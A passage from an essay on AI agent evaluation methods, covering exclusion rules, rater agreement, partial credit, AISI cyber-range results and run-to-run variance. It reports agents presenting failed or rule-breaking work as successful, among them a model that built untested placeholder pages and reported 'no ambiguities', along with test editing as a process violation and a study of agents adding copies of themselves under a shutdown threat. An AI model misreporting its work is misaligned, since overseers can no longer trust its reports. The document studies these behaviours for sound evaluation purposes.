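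It is hard to tell how much this matters for the newer PentestGPT system. Its runs on Bob and Tr0ll averaged about nine decisions, so the limits of 30 and 40 seem generous, but that average covers only the runs that the researchers admitted. It would leave out a run that they excluded at decision 30. A report of "3 of 3 admitted runs" should therefore include the number of runs launched.

Three exploratory runs on a longer target show how difficult the rule is to apply. Each reached a limit of 60 decisions without gaining control of the machine, and the researchers describe all three as stalled. A run counts as stalled only if the agent finds nothing new, but in these runs it was still recording new evidence as it returned to the same parts of the target. Another rater might conclude that the limit had cut off runs that were still making progress, and exclude them instead of counting them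 as failures. The runs don't affect the main results, because the researchers reported them separately.

Whether to exclude a refusal depends on what the study is measuring. Some early runs failed because the provider restricts risky cybersecurity work and the researchers did not yet have approved access. Leaving these runs out makes sense in a study of how well the model reasons, but a study of what an ordinary customer could do with the model should count them as failures.

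Evaluators should apply their exclusion rules to successes as well. In *Rebuild Dossier*, Fawcett (2026) tested whether a coding agent could diagnose a known fault. The agent passed all three tests, but the success did not count because it had installed a newer version of a software component that did not contain the fault, which left nothing to diagnose. Evaluators can also repeat runs that fail for technical reasons instead of dropping them. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) do this in *Memphis*, a benchmark in which agents manage simulated workers, and state that no such failures occurred in their final round.

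### Do two raters choose the same category?

The Memphis benchmark is based on a real experiment in Cairo, where the model GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers by chat to build as many USB desk lamps as possible within a budget. They built two lamps. In the benchmark, an agent takes over the same job with simulated workers and shops.

Ahmed and Khalil checked whether agents in the simulation repeated the mistakes that the model had made in Cairo. They labelled 15 runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 by Claude Opus 5.5 for four failures, such as stopping the search for a scarce part while more was still available, which gave 120 yes-or-no labels. One instance of each model then labelled the same runs with the run names removed.

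The two model raters agreed on 107 of the 120 labels, or 89%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share to expect if each rater said "yes" as often as before but at random. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. The Opus rater marked 62 failures and the Sol rater 75, so

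p_e = (62/120 × 75/120) + (58/120 × 45/120) ≈ 0.504

κ = (0.892 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.78

Correcting for chance agreement is especially important for rare categories. If two raters each call a random 5% of failed runs near-misses, they will agree on about 90% of the runs, because both usually say "no". Their kappa will be about zero.

Ahmed and Khalil had marked only 43 failures. Their kappa with the Opus rater was 0.65, which works out to agreement on 99 of the 120 labels. With the Sol rater it was 0.50, or agreement on 88. The totals imply that the Sol rater marked every failure the researchers marked, and 32 more. This looks more like a different threshold of evidence for a "yes" than like random error.

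GPT-6.1 Sol's most common failure depends on who labels the runs, and so does the problem a developer would work on first. By the researchers' labels, its most common mistake was passing over ready-made lamp stands or buying too few of them, in 9 of 15 runs, while it gave up a search too early in 7. Both model raters labelled 14 of the 15 runs as giving up a search too early, making that the most common failure.

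Even the 0.78 may overstate how reliable the ratings are. The raters worked from audits, in which another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 had explained why each run fell short, rather than from the original records. Two raters who read the same explanation are likely to agree more often than two who have to find their own. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Zhu and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 300 runs and found a kappa of 0.95. But the judge was deciding whether a run had succeeded, which is usually easier than deciding why it failed, so the result does not validate their six failure types.

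### Categories fixed before the runs

Defining categories before seeing the results prevents evaluators from fitting the definitions to those results. Otherwise, if a new method they favour has several failures that came fairly close, they may be tempted to define "near-miss" so that it includes them.

Fawcett did so for a tool that gives a coding agent a specification and some tests, from which the agent rebuilds an existing application. The four outcomes were:

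- clean success;
- a violation of the process rules, for example by editing the tests or building pages that no test yet required;
- an honest report that a missing credential had blocked the work;
- a wrong diagnosis, in which the agent senses that something is wrong but spends its effort on an incorrect cause.

The wrong-diagnosis pattern had appeared in an earlier experiment, and Fawcett gave it its own category so that it would not be lost in a vague "partial" result. Drawing categories from one set of runs and applying them to another is a sound method.

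Runs don't always fit predefined categories. The earlier experiment used its own criteria to classify runs as success, failure or partial. In three runs, a weaker model faced a fault in the test environment and edited working application code, which counted as failure under those criteria. But each time it had also correctly suspected that the environment was at fault. Fawcett reported three failures, then described the pattern as a distinct outcome. This keeps the count consistent with the original criteria, and the new category can be used for future runs.

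An early definition also does not prevent later mistakes. In October 2026, Fawcett froze the report in favour of a revised paper and published a list of corrections. According to one correction, the report had swapped the conditions of two runs, so each result appeared under the wrong heading.

### Failures that the agent reports as successes

Agents also differ in whether they admit a failure. In one of the rebuilds, a weaker model was supposed to build only what the tests required. Six of the small application's eight parts had no tests, but the model created placeholder pages for all eight and then reported "no ambiguities". The existing tests all passed, and Fawcett found the violation only by looking at the files.

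Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, made this distinction early on. Five people checked the work of a web agent on 15 real websites and sorted its failures by hand. A failure was "self-aware" if the agent stated that it had not completed the task, and "oblivious" if it gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action without noticing. The agent failed 26.9% of the tasks, with 14.1% self-aware and 12.8% oblivious. The system is long out of date, but its results on two travel sites still show why the distinction is useful:

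| Site | All failures | Self-aware | Oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 72.7% | 4.5% | 68.2% |
| Google Flights | 64.3% | 57.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates on the two sites are fairly similar, but the failures would have affected a customer very differently. On Google Flights the agent usually reported that it had failed, so the customer could have booked the flight another way, while on Booking.com it mostly presented a wrong result as correct.

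Whether an agent reports its result accurately is separate from how close it came to finishing the task. The receipts agent that saved the right total under the wrong name nearly succeeded, but because it declared the task finished, the office may not notice the error until somebody looks for the file. An agent that stopped after five receipts and said so would have been further from the goal but, for some users, less trouble. Evaluators can record the agent's final claim in an extra column beside the checked result, though this would not show whether a false claim was a mistake or deliberate.

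### Should near-misses count as failures?

Near-misses should count as failures in the success rate. A person who needs the correct total gets nothing from a run that almost produced it, and an attacker who almost gains administrator rights still lacks them. Deciding what counts as "close" also takes much more judgment than applying a good success rule. Finally, evaluators mark failures that nearly succeeded but hardly ever mark lucky successes, such as a run in which two mistakes cancelled out, so adding near-misses to the successes can only make an agent look better.

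Counting near-misses separately can point to a small change that might make a large difference. While preparing their experiments, Lovelace and colleagues noticed a run that ended one step short of full control of the machine. The part of the system that carries out tasks had used some of its few turns looking things up in stored notes, which a plain "failed" would not have shown them, so they let only the planning part use the notes.

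To find out whether a small change would have turned a near-miss into a success, evaluators have to make the change and run the agent again, preferably alongside runs with an irrelevant change of the same size. Fawcett did this after GPT-6 Astra stalled partway through a rebuild, apparently because of how the instructions were worded. In a randomised test planned in advance, the agent stalled in all five runs with the original wording, all five with a rewording that kept the same meaning, and none of the five with the clarified wording. Removing the stall did not guarantee success, however. In two earlier runs with clarified instructions, the agent got past the stall both times but passed all the visible tests only once.

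## What does partial credit add to a count of full successes?

If one receipts run stops after 5 receipts and another after 38, both count as failures. A near-miss mark might distinguish the second run, but it wouldn't show how much of the task either run completed. Partial credit gives every run a score between 0 and 1 for how far it got, usually by checking milestones, as the Virginia researchers did with their 14-item checklists.

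### Three ways to score progress

The simplest score is the share of milestones that a run reached. Suppose the evaluators check whether the agent read all 40 receipts, set aside the two duplicates, worked out the right total and saved it in total.txt. A run that saved the right total under the wrong name reached three of the four milestones and scores 75%. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses this kind of score. For a task with n checks,

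S = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

where bᵢ is 1 if the run passes check i and 0 if it doesn't. Some checks have others as prerequisites, and a run that fails a prerequisite also fails the checks that depend on it. A task counts as a success only if S = 1, so the partial score never changes the success rate.

Evaluators can also report a success rate for each milestone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied whether agents that run an online service make too many copies of themselves when demand rises. They gave each model ten runs and defined four milestones: noticing the overload, deciding to add copies, adding at least one, and getting the service back to normal. The rate for milestone k is

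SR_k = (runs that reached milestone k) / (all runs)

For Llama-3.1-70B, the four milestone rates were 100%, 100%, 70% and 40%. Three runs failed to add a copy, and three more added one but did not restore the service. The mean of the four rates, 77.5%, is also the average share of milestones reached per run, so the simple score summarizes the milestone rates without showing where the runs stopped.

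A third kind of score gives milestones different weights and adds a bonus for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, set agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company and gave each checkpoint points according to its importance. Their partial completion score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with 90% of the points scores 45%, and the last tenth of the points is worth another 55 percentage points. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress but give agents a strong incentive to finish.

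The best model in their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. Readers can work out from these two figures that it earned 48.3% of the points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it did not finish, so most of its failures were not close. This calculation requires the completion rate, because an agent that earned 79% of the points on every task and never finished one would also score 39.3%. *The Agent Company*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark that runs in AISI's Inspect software, describes a cleaner solution, which is to report pass or fail and checkpoint progress as separate figures.

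Some benchmarks count a partial score as a success if it is high enough. In *AgencyBench* (2026), an agent passes a task if it gets at least 60% of the available score, so a "pass" can be unfinished work that would count as a failure in WebArena-Pro. AgencyBench's "pass@k" also differs from the usual measure, because k is the number of feedback rounds rather than independent runs.

### AISI's range "The Last Ones"

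AISI publishes both completions and progress for The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The range has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 stages, from first access to control of the whole network. AISI calls these stages "steps", but an agent can take many actions to complete one. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range. Agents get up to 100 million tokens per run, and recent models usually get ten runs. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so finishing it does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

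AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 stages on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 stages without finishing any run. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs in AISI's tests, although chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an AISI result of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI later gave 3 of 10 and did not explain the difference.

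AISI's charts show the range between the best and worst run at each token budget, and some of the spread can also be worked out from the published averages. Mythos Preview's first ten runs completed about 220 stages. The three full runs account for 96, leaving about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. At least one run must therefore have stopped at stage 18 or earlier, 14 or more stages behind the best. The failed runs averaged only slightly more stages than Opus 4.6's runs, so most of Mythos Preview's six-stage lead comes from the three runs that finished.

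AISI reports that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, across all the budgets it tested. The Decoder describes a later version of AISI's chart in which GPT-4o flattens out early while the newest models climb steeply after 1 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, every model would have had zero completions.

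Gains between 10 and 100 million tokens are harder to interpret for models that had fewer runs beyond 10 million. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs up to the full 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. For these three models, the averages below and above 10 million tokens come from different sets of runs, so a change may not be due to the larger budget.

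McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether the curves had levelled off by 100 million tokens. They counted a curve as level if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, three of five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, though still below 32 stages.

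With five runs per model, the rule classifies a curve as still rising if even one run completes one more stage after 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview's curve was level, so none of its runs completed another stage in the second half of its budget, which suggests that the unfinished runs were stuck and not just short of tokens. For the three models that were still improving, the averages at 100 million tokens are lower bounds on what they could do with more.

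### Telling apart models that all score zero

Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones, so only the progress scores could separate them. AISI still uses these scores to compare weaker models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. Neither Claude model had ever finished the range, so a count of completions would not have shown how the open-weight models compared with them.

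Progress scores also give more information per run, which matters when runs are expensive. AISI says a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. If ten such runs all fail, the success count is zero, but the number of stages each run completed still gives an average and a spread. The ten runs are still only ten independent attempts, not 320 separate observations, because a run that gets stuck at stage 11 misses all 21 later stages as a result.

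Milestone rates can show where a change in conditions takes effect. In the standard version of Zhang and colleagues' test, o4-mini reached the four milestones in 100%, 100%, 90% and 90% of runs. When the task included a threat to shut the agent down, the rates were 100%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The completion rate shows only the fall from 90% to 30%, while the milestone rates show that most of the loss occurred at the second milestone, where the agent decides whether to add copies. Three of the four runs that got past it finished the task.

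However, a good score on the parts of a task does not guarantee a good overall result. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared a web agent that decides one step at a time with one that plans everything in advance. The planner was better at choosing the right element on a page, with 89% accuracy, but the step-by-step agent had the higher overall success rate, at 38.41%.

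### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each make ten runs of a task with equally weighted milestones. The first reaches half the milestones in every run. The second completes the task in five runs and reaches no milestones in the other five.

| | Always stops halfway | Finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of milestones | 50% | 50% |
| Runs finished | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
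| pass@3 | 0% | 92% |
| Score with TheAgentCompany's bonus | 25% | 50% |

For a user who wants the job done without help, the first agent is useless and the second is a reasonable choice if they can retry. A user who plans to finish the work by hand might prefer the first because its results are predictable. The bonus for finishing separates the two agents' scores, but a pass threshold can reverse their order. If the first agent always reached 60% of the milestones, AgencyBench's rule would pass all ten of its runs and only five of the second agent's.

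An average is generally a poor guide to the number of full successes. Ten runs of The Last Ones that average 22 stages could include anywhere from zero to six. The average guarantees at least one full success only if it is above 31.

Real agents, too, can rank differently by partial credit than by full completions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. When both models could take several actions at once, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% compared with 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% compared with 18.2%).

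The paper concludes from such results that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion. Its figures don't fit that conclusion well. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was 5.3 percentage points higher, at 54.8%, and its completion rate was 7.6 points higher, at 20.6%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokens in either direction. The benchmark does show that the two measures can differ widely on long tasks. None of the models in the paper's comparison completed any task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, but their partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

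### Why milestones do not convert into completions

An agent that has reached 80% of the milestones may not have done 80% of the work, because some milestones are much harder than others. The score also depends on how finely the evaluators divide the task. For example, a receipts run that reads all 40 files but overlooks the duplicates and saves the wrong total scores 25% on the list of four milestones. If the evaluators counted each receipt as its own milestone and kept the other three, the same run would score 40 out of 43, or 93%.

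Partial credit can also be too low when an agent takes an unexpected route. For example, an agent might find the correct total in an existing expense report and never open the receipts. If every other check requires the agent to have read the receipts, the run scores zero even though its answer is correct. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by checking only the final state of the computer, in no fixed order. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives credit for earlier checkpoints when the final product is correct, but this helps only successful runs. An agent that takes an unusual route and fails near the end still gets too little credit.

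Checking only the final state may miss part of the request. The OSWorld 2.0 paper gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluators check only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route.

A single blocking step can also prevent an evaluation from measuring an agent's ability at later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs. An agent blocked at the last of 32 stages would average 31 completed stages and never finish, and one small improvement could turn many of its failures into successes. If the block comes early, the same improvement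 might greatly raise both the average and the number of full successes, or it might only get the agent to the next block.

Evaluators can't tell from a progress curve alone why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 reached stage 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until stage 11, where it stalled. AISI notes that GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular stage or the ability to keep a long plan going. Evaluators would make different predictions about the next model depending on which explanation is correct.

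### Multiplying milestone rates

When a run has to pass its milestones in order, the chance of finishing is a product:

P(finish) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₁ and M₂) × …

Every factor after the first is a conditional rate: the share of runs that reach a milestone among those that reached all the earlier ones. The rates that Zhang and colleagues publish are shares of all runs, so multiplying them gives the wrong answer. For o4-mini under the shutdown threat, 100% × 40% × 30% × 30% is 3.6%, although three of the ten runs finished. The calculation penalises the agent at the third and fourth milestones for runs it had already lost at the second. With conditional rates the product is

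10/10 × 4/10 × 3/4 × 3/3 = 3/10

Multiplying the pass rates for each stage correctly gives the completion rate, but evaluators have already counted that directly. The product would be more useful for an agent that has never finished, but then at least one of the pass rates is unknown. If no run gets past stage 11, nobody has observed how often the agent passes stage 12. Evaluators can estimate that rate by starting new runs from a prepared stage 11. Those runs measure something slightly different, since the agent starts without the notes, discoveries and mistakes it would have accumulated in earlier stages.

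### Did average progress predict completions?

AISI's results allow a rough test. Suppose all 32 stages of The Last Ones were equally hard, so that an agent passed each with the same probability p and stopped at its first failure. Its average number of stages would be p + p² + … + p³², and its completion rate would be p³². Opus 4.6 averaged 16 stages, which corresponds to a completion rate of about 22%, or two runs in ten, but it finished none. The first Mythos Preview averaged 22 stages, which corresponds to about 46%, but it finished 30%. Both models would be expected to fall short of these predictions if a few late stages are much harder than the rest. But each model had only ten runs, so chance could explain either shortfall.

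Average progress showed the direction of change better than the count of completions, which stayed at zero while newer models got further along the chain. But the averages were a poor guide to when the first completion would come or how many there would be. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got halfway on average, and a model announced two months later finished three times in ten. Opus 4.6's average of 16 would have been the same if a late stage had gone on blocking every model for another year.

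AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests on one with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These counts separate the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was one obstacle away from finishing or had barely started.

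## How much do results change from one run to the next?

On a benchmark with many tasks, some of the random variation in an agent's results averages out, because lucky successes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation remains.

### Ten rounds of 500 coding tasks

The researchers tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real program and automated tests check the result. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for this kind of work) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. Each was also run at two temperatures, a recommended value for that model and 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In each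 of the twelve resulting conditions, the researchers completed ten rounds of all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Within a single condition, the best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation, which measures how far a round typically falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is a better measure of variation than the gap between best and worst, which tends to widen as evaluators add rounds.

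If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across rounds, two single rounds will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many published improvements are of this size and are based on one round per agent.

Results vary much more on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Five runs on a randomly chosen task would therefore all fail 47.1% of the time and give a mix of successes and failures 37.4% of the time. Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a pass@1 of 63.5%, gave mixed results 27.1% of the time.

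### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Four of the six agents had a higher standard deviation at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, and the other two had the same standard deviation at both. In principle, the same input should always produce the same output at temperature 0, because the model always picks the most probable next token.

One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). On a server that runs a language model, the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on a slightly different text.

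Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0, both very near the start of a run.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, and later inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

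This shows how a trivial difference can grow into a different strategy, but not how often such a difference decides the result. Nearly all pairs of runs split early, including pairs in which both runs succeed. On about 63% of tasks, DeepSWE-preview's five runs all had the same result, although their texts differed almost from the beginning.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, unless people will also use the agent at that temperature.

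### Chance within tasks and the choice of tasks

A benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks as well as on luck during the runs. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i. The between-task variance is the variance of these chances, and it is large when the agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. The within-task variance of a single run is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is 0 for a task that the agent always or never solves, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance is 50%. For N tasks with m runs each,

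variance of the score = (between-task variance) / N + (average within-task variance) / (N × m)

Running each task more times reduces only the variance that comes from chance within tasks, while adding tasks also reduces the variance that comes from differences between tasks. With a fixed number of runs, evaluators therefore learn more about an agent's general ability by spreading them over many tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Using 100 tasks with 4 runs each gives a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimated score) 68% lower than using 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

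Repeating the same 500 tasks measures only the random variation in results on each task. According to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that is enough if people care about those particular tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public. It is not enough for estimating performance across a wider field that the tasks represent, which NIST calls generalized accuracy.

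When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Wang compared many pairs of models question by question and found that variation between repeated answers to the same question usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions. Extra runs are therefore especially useful for comparisons. Suppose two models each score around 50% on the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate Codex. If each model attempts every problem once and the analysis ignores which problems each solved, their scores must differ by about 11 points to pass a conventional significance test. Comparing the models problem by problem, with each model's results averaged over many attempts, lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

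### Does chance within tasks explain the observed spread?

The published results allow a check. For one task, write q for the within-task variance p(1 − p). The chance that five runs do not all have the same result is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5q(1 − q)

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this averages 37.4% over the tasks. Since q cannot exceed 0.25, the average within-task variance is between about 0.081 and 0.100. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a predicted standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for a round, compared with an observed 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the prediction is 1.1 to 1.2 points and the observed value is 1.1. A standard deviation calculated from ten rounds is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so both observed values are consistent with the predictions. If something such as a slow server had affected whole rounds, the observed spread would probably have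 been larger than predicted.

The same calculation shows what to expect from smaller benchmarks. Assume an average within-task variance of 0.09. With a pass@1 of 34.4%, the two variances add up to 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, which leaves 0.136 for the variance between tasks. If a smaller benchmark had the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the standard deviations in percentage points would be:

| | 500 tasks | 30 tasks | 12 tasks |
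|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within tasks, 1 run each | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Chance within tasks, 10 runs each | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Choice of tasks | 1.6 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Both, 1 run each | 2.1 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Both, 10 runs each | 1.7 | 7.0 | 11.0 |

When an agent attempts each of 12 tasks once, its score typically differs from its average on those tasks by about one task, or 8.3 points. Running each task ten times removes most of this variation, but it reduces the total uncertainty about the agent's score on similar tasks only from 13.7 to 11.0 points.

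Evaluators can estimate run-to-run variation much more precisely from the results on each task than from a few overall scores. Wang simulated 100 tasks with five runs each and estimated the variance of the overall score both ways. The estimates based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual tasks.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing a figure called the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

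ICC = (between-task variance) / (between-task variance + average within-task variance)

The ICC is 1 for an agent that always solves the same 3 of 10 tasks and 0 for one that has a 30% chance of solving each task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the variances above give an ICC of about 0.60.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested two agents with web search on GAIA, the set of questions for general-purpose assistants, with 64 runs per question. These are the intraclass correlations they found:

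| Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| Level 2 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| Level 3 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

The values ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71, depending on the model, on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents.

The researchers conclude that when a developer replaces one agent with another, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. Their own results fit this rule poorly. On level 3, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. Together with the ICCs, these figures imply that two runs on the same question had different results about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and about 18% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore less consistent on a given question. Its ICC was still twice as high, because its chance of success varied much more from question to question. The rise in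 accuracy would be convincing even if the ICC had not risen.

They also report that the estimates settle after 8 to 16 runs per question on levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on level 3. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Much of this drift probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed question averages as the between-task variance. With only a few runs, chance still has a large effect on those averages. Standard estimators subtract the variance expected from chance, which should let evaluators use fewer runs.

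### Are better agents more consistent?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task from GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all runs have the same result, and close to 0 if they are evenly split. Consistency was low across all the models, and recent ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

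Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. But the formula may also explain part of the result, because it gives high scores to agents that consistently fail. An agent that succeeds in 5% of all runs cannot score below 0.81, while one that succeeds in half of them can score anything from 0 to 1.

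Agents' results tend to vary most on tasks at the edge of their ability. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose variation. In five rounds, the model passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality index still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a total can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42 of 50 computer-use tasks in all five rounds, on two tasks in four rounds and on six tasks in none. It might be much less consistent on harder tasks.

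How much results vary also depends on the kind of work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar from run to run. But on one problem the gain depended on finding an unexpected way to restate the training objective, which the agent did in only two of four runs.

### Hardware can shift every run

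Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and scaffold on the same tasks under six settings for computing resources. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a command line. Under the strictest setting, the system ended a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources for its task. With no cap, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

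Tripling the allowance reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

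Evaluators who repeat a test on the same machine won't notice this effect, because it shifts every run in the same direction. It matters most when they compare their score with someone else's from different hardware. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, but did not formally measure this. It recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. The developers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when setting the time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0.

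### How many rounds does it take to detect a gain?

Suppose two agents differ by Δ points on average and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of rounds each agent needs as

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The researchers applied the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their experiment:

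| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 rounds per agent, or 36,000 runs for two agents on 500 tasks. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 rounds per agent.

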